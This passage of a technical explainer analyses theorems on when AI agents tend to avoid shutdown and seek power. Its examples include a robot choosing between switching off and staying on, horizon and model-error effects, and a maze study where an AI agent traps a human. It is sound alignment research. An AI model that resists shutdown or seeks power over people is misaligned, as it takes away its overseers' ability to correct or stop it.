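| 2 | 0.1 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.243 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.469 | 0.360 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.750 | 0.042 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.289 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.600 | less than 0.001 |

A small shortfall ε lowers the share that must avoid shutdown by roughly ε, regardless of the number of alternatives. That share falls below half once ε passes about 0.17 with two alternatives, or about 0.4 with nine.

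In the "may do either" column, the agent's behaviour depends on facts about the agent that the rewards and ε don't determine. An agent that chooses uniformly at random among the acceptable outcomes treats them all alike, so by symmetry it still avoids shutdown for two thirds of reward functions on average when n = 2. An agent that dislikes effort, and so takes the nearest acceptable outcome, would shut down whenever shutdown is acceptable, which is the case for 53 per cent of reward functions at n = 2 and ε = 0.2.

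The calculation covers only deterministic policies because near-optimality limits how often a randomising policy can shut down but does not rule shutdown out. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 0, the best alternative has a reward of 1, and a policy must come within ε = 0.1 of the best. A deterministic policy must then stay on, but a randomising policy can shut down one time in ten if it otherwise goes to the best outcome.

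If staying on yields strictly more reward than shutdown, any deterministic policy whose return is within a small enough ε of the best policy's will stay on, but ε may have to be extremely small when the two options yield almost the same reward. If ε is large enough, every policy falls within it, so no such result could hold for all values of ε. In practice, researchers rarely know ε for a trained system, because measuring it would require knowing the best policy.

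### Choosing outcomes and choosing actions

The random chooser in the first table picks an outcome at random and then follows a policy that reaches it, which may take a great deal of skill. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with driving to a random destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

An agent that picks actions at random can have a very different chance of survival from one that picks outcomes at random. Suppose survival requires one particular sequence of ten moves, with five possible actions at each step. An agent that picks each action at random survives about once in 9.8 million tries, since 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. Now suppose that a thousand outcomes lie beyond the sequence and that death is a single outcome. If an agent can reach all 1,001 outcomes and picks one at random, it survives 1,000 times out of 1,001.

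Real agents mostly fall between these two. If any mistake is fatal, an agent that makes the right move 99 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten steps, and one that does so 90 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance. Noise in carrying out a plan therefore makes survival rarer, but noise in choosing an outcome does not. In the earlier example, noise in choosing only raised the number of orders in which survival was more likely than death. Knowing that an agent is "noisy" or "suboptimal" is therefore not enough to predict which effect will occur.

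The theorem's prediction also depends on what the parameter attaches rewards to. In their larger example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli imagine an agent with five actions that dies unless it first climbs down a ladder. If the rewards belong to the actions and the agent takes the one with the highest reward, climbing down is best for only a fifth of permutations, so most reward functions lead the agent to its death. If the rewards instead belong to the situations it can end up in later, most reward functions lead it to survive, because climbing down leads to nearly all of those situations.

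Both predictions follow from Theorem 3.6, with n = 4 in the first case and a much larger n in the second. The theorem implies that agents tend towards the larger set of whatever their rewards are attached to. This makes them tend to survive only if those things are outcomes that require survival. The paper describes agents that are retargetable only over actions as less worrying, but also less useful. For example, it is hard to get an agent to clean a room by rewarding particular movements regardless of where they lead.

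So the paper relaxes one part of optimality for these simple rules and keeps another. An optimal policy picks the best outcome and also knows how to get there. The maximiser, satisficer and noisy chooser differ in how they pick, but the model gives all of them perfect control over what happens next. (The paper also discusses learning algorithms that may never find their way out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where skill is no longer guaranteed.)

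### Passing without an incentive

An agent has an incentive to stay on if staying on helps it achieve a goal. The random chooser passes the test even though no such incentive affects its choice of outcome. If death had a utility of 10 and both fruits had a utility of 0, it would still survive two times out of three. The rule driven by a number from 1 to 6 also passes, although it has no utilities, and so does an agent that always picks the cherry. The definition only places requirements on settings that favour A. The cherry-picking agent has no such settings, so it counts as retargetable even though nothing can change its target.

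If an agent's choice rule ignores the names of outcomes and always picks one of them, the agent's average chance of survival over the six orders of the utilities is exactly two thirds, because each outcome gets each utility equally often. This holds for the maximiser, the minimiser, the random chooser, the satisficer with a threshold of 3 and the noisy chooser at any temperature. With n alternatives to shutdown, the average is n/(n + 1). A better choice rule changes which reward functions lead to shutdown, but it doesn't raise the average.

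A maximiser shuts down if and only if shutdown is the best outcome by its own reward function, so a designer who knows how to write that function can make it shut down. Changing the reward function has no effect on the random chooser. Designers want agents to be retargetable in the everyday sense that people can redirect them, but Turner and Tadepalli worry that retargetability comes with many settings that lead to outcomes the designers didn't intend.

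An agent that picks a distant outcome at random and pursues it competently will still keep itself running on the way, and people trying to switch it off will have the same trouble whatever made it pick that outcome. Incentives are therefore arguably irrelevant if the aim is to predict behaviour. This is a fair argument for agents with such competence, but it makes the theorem a statement about how many outcomes require survival. Evidence that a particular system will act in line with those numbers has to come from elsewhere. When Turner posted the paper online, he wrote that he regards the results as informative about decision-makers that "care about things", meaning those that decide by, for example, how many diamonds or paperclips a decision leads to. That description fits the maximiser and the satisficer much better than the random chooser.

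The generalisation means that the original theorems can't be dismissed merely because real agents don't maximise. The counting result still holds for agents that aim for "good enough", choose noisily or draw from the top tenth of options, provided they treat outcomes alike except for their utilities. It can be avoided only if the agent favours some outcomes regardless of their utilities, the possible reward functions are limited, or the environment lacks the required copies.

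Environments of the last kind are easy to construct. Suppose switching off leads to Off for certain, while leaving the Dock offers two gambles. One gives a 70 per cent chance of the Kitchen and a 30 per cent chance of the Workshop, and the other reverses these chances. The robot has two options after leaving and only one after switching off, but neither gamble is a copy of a guaranteed outcome. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 can be assigned to Off, the Kitchen and the Workshop in six orders, and switching off is the best choice in four of them. If Off gets the 9, for instance, the better gamble has an expected reward of only 7. Counting options is therefore not enough without symmetry, whether the agent maximises reward or follows some other rule.

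Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They note that the results are no cause for concern if a system's goals match human interests, and do not apply if its decisions aren't retargetable. They also do not see how to apply Theorem 3.6 to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, although the theorem doesn't assume a finite environment.

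Another of their conjectures concerns agents that are still working out what to do. If a procedure gets closer to some final choice rule the longer it runs, and that rule favours B, they expect that, under mild conditions, the procedure will already favour B after some finite time. Their example is value iteration, which computes optimal values by repeatedly updating rough estimates. The conditions would have to deal with ties, because a procedure that approaches the satisficer's choices could lean slightly towards death in all four tied orders at every finite time. It would then favour death by 4 to 2 however long it ran.

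## How far ahead the agent plans

All the choice rules so far took distant outcomes into account, but many real agents don't. In one earlier example, the household robot shut itself down because it discounted heavily (γ = 0.5). In another, it discounted less (γ = 0.9) but shut itself down because it looked only one step ahead. With three steps of lookahead, the robot with γ = 0.9 would have gone to the Workshop, but the robot with γ = 0.5 would still have shut itself down however far ahead it looked.

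### Discounting, lookahead and episode length

The discount rate γ describes how much the agent cares about later reward. Lookahead depth is the number of steps whose consequences it can work out before it acts. Episode length matters for agents that learn. Trainers usually run an agent for a limited number of steps, reset the environment and start again, so a reward that would have arrived after the reset can't affect what the agent learns. (The length of task that an AI system can complete is something else again, because it also depends on how reliably the system carries out each step.)

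*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses a separate symbol for each of the three. It sets γ to 1 throughout, so its agents give early and late rewards in an episode equal weight, even if they search only one step ahead.

The distinction affects whether we should expect an agent to seek power. Suppose an agent cares about the distant future but can't search that far ahead. It can't tell which tools or rooms it will eventually need, so collecting resources and keeping options open is a sensible rule of thumb. An agent with γ near 0 has no use for this rule, because it doesn't care about the rewards those options would bring.

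A hard cutoff also behaves differently from a gradual discount. In a deterministic environment, empowerment, an older measure of control, depends on how many states the agent could be in after exactly n steps. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose n, and that the result can depend on whether n is even or odd. For example, suppose a robot starts in a hall and must move at every step, either from the hall to one of four rooms or from a room back to the hall. After an odd number of steps it could be in any of the four rooms, but after an even number it can only be in the hall. POWER takes every future step into account, and it converges to a single value as γ approaches 1.

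### The two ends of the discount scale

At γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, every possible next state is equally likely to be the best, however many options lie beyond it. At the Dock, switching off is therefore optimal for half of all reward functions. The Kitchen still has more POWER than Off, but at γ = 0 that gives the robot no reason to go there.

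For other discount rates, we can calculate the share exactly if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Let x, k and w be the rewards of Off, the Kitchen and the Workshop. As a weighted average per step, switching off is worth x. Leaving is worth k if the robot stays in the Kitchen and (1 − γ)k + γw if it goes on to the Workshop, so the better of these is k + γ · max(w − k, 0). The average of this quantity is 1/2 + γ/6. Since x is uniform, the chance that x is lower is the same number:

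share of reward functions for which leaving is optimal = 1/2 + γ/6.

The share rises steadily from one half to two thirds. Turner and colleagues give an equivalent formula for a similar small map.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) applies their theorem to an agent that can go right, go left or shut down. It concludes that, for any discount rate and most reward functions, going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left, and going left is at least as likely to be optimal as shutting down. Proposition 6.9 allows even splits, like the robot's at γ = 0, so changing γ can greatly change the size of the majority even when it doesn't change which option the majority favors.

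A longer horizon can make shutdown optimal for more reward functions if the step-by-step copy that the proposition requires is missing. Suppose the robot can choose between two permanent shutdown modes and three doors, which lead through separate corridors to the same storeroom, where it must stay. At γ = 0, the robot compares five next states, and going through a door is best for three fifths of reward functions. With γ near 1, it compares three places to stay forever. Two of them are shutdown modes, so going through a door is best for only about a third of reward functions.

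Results about γ = 1 also don't automatically apply to agents that discount slightly. Turner and colleagues use a classic result that every reward function has a discount rate below 1 beyond which its optimal policies no longer change. But no single rate works for all reward functions. If the rewards are 0.95 in Off, 0 in the Kitchen and 1 in the Workshop, switching off is worth 0.95 per step and leaving is worth γ, so the robot leaves only if γ is above 0.95. If the reward in Off is 0.999 instead, γ has to be above 0.999.

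### An investment that pays off late

Gaining resources often costs something at first. Suppose an agent can give up c of reward per step for k steps and then receive g more per step forever. With discounting, the cost adds up to c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) and the gain to gγᵏ/(1 − γ). Investing pays if

γᵏ > c/(c + g).

Now suppose the agent doesn't discount but adds up rewards over only the next d steps. The cost is ck and the gain is g(d − k), so investing pays if

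d > k(c + g)/g.

With c = 0.5, g = 0.1 and k = 5, the thresholds are a discount factor γ of about 0.964 and a lookahead of 30 steps. An agent that both discounts and has limited lookahead must look more than 30 steps ahead, as the table shows for the same investment.

| Discount rate γ | Fewest steps of lookahead at which the agent invests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 35 |
| 0.98 | 43 |
| 0.97 | 62 |
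| 0.965 | 109 |
| 0.96 | No lookahead is enough |

The agent's behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold, although the value of investing changes only slightly. With unlimited lookahead, investing lowers the agent's weighted average reward by about 0.01 per step at γ = 0.96 and raises it by about 0.015 at γ = 0.97. Someone who tested an agent that doesn't discount might see no investment at 10, 20 and 30 steps of lookahead, then all five steps of investment at 31.

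A change like this is easiest to see in a single agent with a fixed goal. Different reward functions have different thresholds, so the share of them that favour an action can change smoothly with γ, as in the formula 1/2 + γ/6. The threshold is also less sharp for near-optimal agents, which may make either choice when the two are almost equally good.

The threshold also falls as the agent completes investment steps. With r of these steps left, the agent must look more than 6r steps ahead to continue. An agent that looks 20 steps ahead therefore won't start the investment, but it will finish it if someone else completes the first two steps. A test that only checks whether the agent starts such projects would miss this.

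Episode length affects what the agent learns to do. In a 20-step episode, an agent that invests at the start gives up 2.5 in reward and gains 1.5, so training discourages investing. In a 100-step episode, it gives up the same amount and gains 9.5.

### POWER in a maze at different discount rates

The discount rate γ can also change which of two states has more POWER. Turner and colleagues compare a state one step away from two terminal states with another that is two steps away from three. With uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 1/2 + γ/4. The state with more options therefore has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

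Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed POWER in a maze of 31 cells. For a single agent with a short horizon (γ = 0.01), POWER was highest at local junctions, where the agent has many possible next moves. With a long horizon, it was highest near the centre of the maze, which is closer to all the other cells.

Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learned an optimal policy for each of many randomly drawn reward functions. The AI agent then learned optimal policies against each of these fixed human policies. The two agents' rewards were independent, so neither had a built-in reason to help or harm the other. They calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all combinations of positions. A negative correlation means that positions that give one agent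 more general ability to achieve goals tend to give the other less.

| Rule | Correlation at γ = 0.1 | Correlation at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The agents' POWER conflicted in all four cases, but a longer horizon did not make the conflict worse overall. When the agents could share a cell, the conflict was weaker at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.1. When they couldn't, the correlation between their POWER was the same at both discount rates, but for different reasons. At γ = 0.1, both agents had less POWER when they were next to each other, because each blocked some of the other's next moves, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. At γ = 0.99, the AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor.

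When the authors tried different discount rates, the advantage of blocking the corridor appeared "fairly abruptly" somewhere above γ = 0.9. They did not publish the data. This looks like the investment threshold, but a single agent's POWER changes continuously with γ, so the sudden change on their maps was probably a steep rise rather than a true jump.

These results measure the value of positions, not how often an agent with a particular goal would block the corridor. The rewards are also unusual because each combination of the two agents' positions has its own random reward, which means the human's rewards change whenever the AI moves. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation.

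### Long-term information in a shallow search

Laidlaw and his co-authors wanted to know why reinforcement learning succeeds in some environments and fails in others. They studied a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions and finishes the episode with random actions, m times for each sequence. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward, and repeats the process at the next step. The effective horizon of an environment combines the depth of the search with the number of random continuations. With A possible actions, it is the smallest value of

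k + log_A(m)

that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

The random continuations run to the end of the episode, so they can include rewards far beyond the k steps that the algorithm searches exhaustively. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example in which every correct action earns an immediate reward. If all the rewards instead come at the end of the episode, the effective horizon stays the same, but a planner that ignored everything beyond its search depth would have to search the whole episode.

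They tested the idea on 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, the Procgen games and simple grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, the action with the best average result under random play was always an optimal action, so one step of search was enough, given accurate averages. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon was at most 10.2. Across environments, the effective horizon also predicted better than earlier measures how much experience two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed.

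The investment example shows how this could affect power-seeking. Suppose the investment takes five steps of work, finished work stays finished, and the agent decides at each step whether to work. If the agent looks one step ahead and counts only the immediate reward, it sees a cost of 0.5 and declines. Suppose instead that it also estimates the reward from the rest of the episode by imagining that it works at each later step with probability one half. In a long episode, the agent almost always finishes the work in these imagined continuations, so the total cost is about the same whether or not it works now. But working now brings the gain forward by two steps on average, so the agent works.

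With accurate averages, this agent invests whenever at least 12 steps remain, although investing is worthwhile only if more than 30 remain. Its shallow search therefore leads it to acquire the resource in some cases where a perfect planner would not. Shallow search can also make the agent invest too rarely. If it had only one chance to start and a single idle step ended the project, the random continuations would rarely finish the project, so the agent would decline to invest unless more than 160 steps remained.

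Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the effective horizon doesn't capture how agents apply lessons from one state to similar ones. The environments in their study also have no chance events after the start, but a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the approach to environments with them. The two-thirds figure shows that finding an optimal policy for a long task often requires very little search. It doesn't measure how often a shallow search would find a way to gain power, because the benchmark games were not designed to study power-seeking.

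### Whether a short horizon makes an agent safe

Giving an agent a short horizon may not prevent it from seeking power, because some power brings benefits quickly. An agent that can give up 0.5 reward for one step to gain 2 per step afterwards will make that trade at any γ above 0.2. A short horizon is most likely to work if the agent really has a low γ, because it then has little reason to give up reward now for a benefit that arrives much later.

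Limiting lookahead gives weaker protection, because an agent can store what it has learned about the distant future in value estimates, which predict how much reward will follow each state. If the estimates are exactly right, an agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value estimate. The robot at the Dock doesn't need to work out a route to the Workshop if it has already learned that being in the Kitchen tends to lead to high reward.

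An agent may not need to search. PPO trains a policy that maps the current situation directly to an action, and it found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 environments. Limiting lookahead would not affect such an agent, because it does not use any. Its far-sighted behaviour comes from training, which made actions more likely when they led to high reward later in the episode.

Habits like these can also persist when they no longer help. Suppose an agent learns to invest at the start of 100-step episodes but cannot tell from its observations how many steps remain. It may then invest with ten steps left, when investing can only reduce its reward. An observer might conclude that the agent was planning beyond the end of the episode, when it was only repeating what had worked before.

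Short episodes discourage investments whose benefits come after the reset, but only if the agent learns its behaviour in those episodes. In 82 of their environments, Laidlaw and colleagues also started PPO from policies that had already learned from human data or from similar environments. Such a policy could include habits that made sense over a longer period. Further training in short episodes would tend to remove a habit that reduces reward within the episode, but it would do little to remove one that doesn't. For example, an agent that keeps spare resources without losing reward could go on doing so even if no episode were long enough for them to be useful.

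## Errors in the agent's model of the world

An agent that looks far enough ahead can still choose badly if its model of the world is wrong. Suppose the household robot plans perfectly in an inaccurate model and does not allow for error in it. The proof about optimal policies then applies to the transitions in that model. The robot therefore tends towards whatever has more options in its model, but what it actually gets depends on the true environment.

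### Missing routes, imaginary routes and wrong odds

Suppose the rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1, so the robot in effect picks one place to stay forever. With an accurate map, it leaves the Dock for two thirds of reward functions and gets an average reward of 0.75 per step.

If the map wrongly shows the Workshop door as locked, the robot leaves for only half of reward functions, as in the earlier count. It isn't trying to gain power, because in its model, leaving gains it none. Leaving does give it power, since the Kitchen's true POWER is 2/3, but the robot never uses that power because it never tries the door. For one reward function in six, the robot switches itself off even though the Workshop would have been the best option.

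Suppose instead that the map shows a Garage beyond the Kitchen where there is only a wall. The robot now compares four places and leaves for three quarters of reward functions. If the Garage has the highest reward, the robot drives at the wall forever and collects the Kitchen's reward. For one reward function in twelve, it leaves although an accurate map would have made it switch itself off. In those cases it tries for power and gains some, but doesn't get the option it left for. If the exit from the Dock really led to a sealed closet, the robot would try for power just as often but gain none, because a closet with no exit has the same POWER as Off.

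A route that exists only in the robot's model can also make it give up power. If the model wrongly shows that the robot can restart itself in any of three other buildings after switching off, then switching off seems to lead to four places (Off itself and the three buildings) and leaving to only two. The robot therefore switches itself off for two thirds of reward functions. It then stays in Off permanently, although its model showed that switching off would keep more options open.

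The agent's model may also include the right routes but give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose the robot has to cross a step to leave the Dock, and if it falls it stays broken at the bottom, in a terminal state with its own random reward. Let q be the probability of a safe crossing in the robot's model. Leaving then has an average expected reward of (2/3)q + (1/2)(1 − q) = 1/2 + q/6. Since the reward in Off is uniform, this is also the share of reward functions for which the robot leaves. If q is 0.9 but the true probability is 0.3, the robot tries to leave for 65 per cent of reward functions, compared with 55 per cent if its model were accurate. Only 30 per cent of its attempts succeed.

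| Error in the model | Leaves the Dock | Leaves with an accurate map | Average reward | Average reward with an accurate map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop door locked | 50% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Imaginary Garage | 75% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Imaginary restart in three buildings | 33% | 67% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Crossing 90% safe, truly 30% | 65% | 55% | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Some errors don't affect the choice. If falling puts the robot in Off instead of a separate broken state, leaving is better whenever one of the rooms has more reward than Off, however small the chance of getting there. The robot tries to leave equally often at q = 0.9 and q = 0.3, and the true odds affect only how often it succeeds.

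These calculations assume that the robot never revises its map. A robot that learned from experience would soon try to go to the Garage and find that it doesn't exist. But it might never find out that the Workshop door is open, because its map gives it no reason to try the handle. Mistakes about missing options can therefore last longer than mistakes about imaginary ones. The imaginary restart is an exception, because a robot that has switched itself off for good can't learn that it was wrong.

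### How small errors add up over time

The examples so far involve one large error each. A learned model is more likely to have small errors everywhere, and their combined effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It takes a single policy and compares its value in the true environment, V, with its value in the model, V̂. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

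|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²),

in the form that Lobel and Parr (2024) give in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of any state. To get ε_T, we add up the differences between the true and the modelled probabilities of all possible next states, ignoring signs, and take the largest such total for any state and policy. If the model moves 1 per cent of the probability from one next state to another, ε_T is 0.02, because the shift counts once at each of the two states.

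The squared term comes from errors in the transitions. With discount rate γ, the agent's reward comes mostly from the next 1/(1 − γ) steps or so, and at each of these steps the true path may diverge from the predicted one. After that, the prediction can be wrong about all the remaining reward, which is worth up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the number of steps by the possible error from each gives the square. An error in the rewards doesn't change where the agent goes, so its effect only adds up from step to step. For an agent that doesn't discount and acts for H steps, the bound is ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4. With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.02, the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for ten steps and 49.5 out of a possible 100 for a hundred steps.

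Lobel and Parr point out that the original proof overcounts. It lets the model misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 per cent. They keep track of how much the true and the predicted distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so with ε_T = 0.02 it is still at least half after 68 steps. This gives the bound

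|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The table compares the two bounds for ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.02, as percentages of the highest possible value.

| Discount rate γ | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 999% | 91% |

The new bound can't be improved, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it exactly. In the true environment, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1. In the model, it moves with probability ε_T/2 at each step to a state with a reward of 0 and stays there forever. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from training models differently, not from better analysis of the same error.

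If an agent's model wrongly includes a 3 per cent chance per step of losing everything, the effect is the same as lowering γ from 0.99 to about 0.96. The slow investment discussed earlier is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.964, so the agent would mistakenly decline it. An agent whose model left out a real 3 per cent risk would make the opposite mistake and invest when it should decline.

The lemma also limits how much an agent can lose by planning in a wrong model. If the model's estimate of every policy's value is off by at most e, the policy that is best in the model is at most 2e worse than the best policy in the real world. An agent that plans perfectly in a slightly wrong model is therefore near-optimal as defined earlier, with ε = 2e. Suppose the model's estimate of each policy's long-run average reward is off by at most 0.05 per step, and there are two alternatives to shutdown.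 By the earlier figures for ε = 0.1, the agent must avoid shutdown for 57 per cent of reward functions and must shut down for 24 per cent. For the other 19 per cent, its choice can depend on which errors the model contains.

For far-sighted agents, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, if the model puts 1 per cent of the probability in the wrong place, twice the bound is over 99 per cent of the highest possible value. That is a worst case, and many models with errors of this size would lead to good choices. But we can't infer from a model's accuracy over one step that an agent will succeed at a plan of several hundred steps.

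Plans that need every step to work are especially fragile. If each step of a fixed plan works with independent probability p, a 20-step plan succeeds with probability p²⁰, which is about 12 per cent at p = 0.9 and 82 per cent at p = 0.99. Suppose success brings a reward of 0.9 per step, failure brings nothing and shutdown brings 0.5. An agent that puts p at 0.99 expects 0.74 from the plan and goes ahead. If p is really 0.9, the expected reward is only 0.11, and the plan fails 88 per cent of the time. An agent that puts p at 0.9 when it is really 0.99 shuts down, although the plan would probably have succeeded. Overconfident agents therefore try to gain power more often, but a smaller share of their attempts succeed.

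Replanning helps a great deal if a failed step only wastes time. An agent with p = 0.9 that checks where it is and tries again will complete all 20 steps within 25 attempts about 97 per cent of the time. Replanning helps much less if a failure ends the plan, for example because someone notices and switches the agent off. It also corrects only the agent's idea of where it is. A robot that still has the Garage on its map will replan its route and drive into the same wall again. Its failures aren't independent, because the same map error causes them all.

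### Planning less far with a poor model

If long plans magnify errors, an agent with a poor model might do better by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They distinguish the discount factor that defines good performance from the one the agent uses to plan. Planning with a lower factor, and so a shorter horizon, can improve performance when the model is estimated from limited data, but with a perfect model it can only save computation.

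Their explanation is overfitting, in which a learner adapts to accidents in its data. For a fixed reward function, they count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transitions. At γ = 0, the only such policy, barring ties, always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The set grows with γ, and for γ close enough to 1 it contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. A far-sighted planner chooses from more policies, so it has more ways to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

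Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each. For each environment, they generated 1,000 datasets of each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 random walks of ten steps. Five walks give only 50 observations for 20 combinations of state and action, an average of 2.5 each. From each dataset, they estimated the transitions and rewards, then found the estimated model's optimal policy at each of eleven discount rates from 0 to 0.99. They measured how well each policy did in the true environment at a discount rate of 0.99.

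The best planning rate averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99, and rose with the amount of data. The same pattern appeared when the agent had an accurate simulator but too little time to search it. RockSample is a standard test problem in which episodes last hundreds of steps. On this problem, a planner that sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures always did best at an intermediate depth of at most 20 steps, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

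The exact numbers probably don't apply to environments where power matters. In the random environments, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so few choices have lasting consequences and a short-sighted planner loses little. Shutdown and slow investments do have lasting consequences, so a short-sighted planner could lose more when they are possible. The paper's theoretical bound is too loose to show how much more, because it allows a planner with γ = 0.5 to lose up to 98 per cent of the highest possible value even with a perfect model.

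If the pattern does hold more widely, it links the accuracy of an agent's model to the agent's incentive to seek power. A designer who tunes the planning rate for performance will choose a low one while the model is poor, and an agent that plans at γ = 0.5 won't make investments that are worthwhile only above 0.964. As the data improve, the best planning rate rises, and the same tuning may take the agent past that threshold without anyone intending to make it more far-sighted. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that sets the planning horizon separately for each state, according to how much model error accumulates around that state. An agent using this method could plan far ahead in familiar surroundings and only a few steps ahead elsewhere.

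### What competence implies about the model

An agent with a badly wrong model will fail at many things, so an agent that succeeds at many long tasks must have a model that is right in many respects. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

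From the choices of such an agent, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a door opens when the robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: press a green button and then see the door open at most k times in a series of pushes, or press a red button and then see it open more than k times. The button it presses shows which result the robot treats as more likely. As we raise k, the robot switches from red to green near the expected number of openings. Dividing that number by the number of pushes gives an estimate of P.

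With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for n = 10, 0.075 for n = 100 and 0.024 for n = 1,000. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on all goals of depth 1,000 must get this probability right to within about 0.07. Richens and colleagues prove that no such estimate is possible for agents that pursue only immediate results, because an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal they consider while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

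The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that observes the full state of a finite environment whose transition probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to partially observable environments and to agents that randomise, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on agents that broke the assumption about failure rates. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly as 1/√n.

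The assumption that matters most for shutdown is that the agent can get from every state to every other state. The proof relies on this because it has the agent return to the same state repeatedly. An environment with a permanent Off state doesn't meet this assumption, so a robot could be excellent at every household task and still be wrong about what happens after it switches itself off, as in the example of the imaginary restart.

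The bound is also weak for rare events. When n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with probability 0.01 can be as large as 0.015, so the agent's choices are consistent with it treating the event as impossible. A door that someone leaves unlocked once in a hundred days might matter a lot to an agent's power but very little to its ordinary tasks. Competence therefore limits errors about common, repeatable events much more than errors about rare or irreversible ones, and opportunities to gain or lose power are often rare or irreversible.

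Richens and colleagues add that an agent's policy can contain a model that the agent doesn't use to plan. They also describe a variant for agents that may be wrong about the world but act almost consistently with their own beliefs, in which the same method recovers the agent's subjective model. If this worked for a real system, researchers could apply the power-seeking theorems to the recovered model and compare the options in it with those the agent actually has.

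### How finely to describe the states

All these calculations take the list of states as given, and some critics of the theorems argue that this makes the results arbitrary. Off could equally be a million slightly different states that look the same to us. If the robot can choose between m versions of Off, each with its own reward, leaving is best for only 2/(m + 2) of reward functions in the long run. That fraction is two thirds for one version, one sixth for ten, and about two in a million for a million.

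Turner once accepted this argument but later rejected it. When engineers build an agent, they decide what information it receives and which actions it can send. These encodings, together with the way the world responds, determine the states and transitions. The claim that Pac-Man has an astronomical number of "game over" states is therefore a factual claim about what the agent's inputs and rewards can distinguish, and it is false. If it were true, Turner says, optimal policies would tend to end the game immediately.

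Having more versions of Off makes shutdown more attractive only if the robot can choose between them. If chance decides which of a million versions it ends up in, the expected reward of switching off is almost exactly 1/2. Leaving is then better whenever either room has a reward above 1/2, which is true for three quarters of reward functions. Splitting Off in this way makes shutdown less attractive.

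Another participant in the debate replied that Turner had only moved the subjective choice to the design of the agent's inputs and actions. He thought that good performance rules out overly coarse descriptions and simplicity rules out absurdly fine ones, so reasonable descriptions would probably lead to the same conclusions about power. Turner answered that which design people will use is an empirical question. Someone who is unsure can work out what the theorems imply for several designs.

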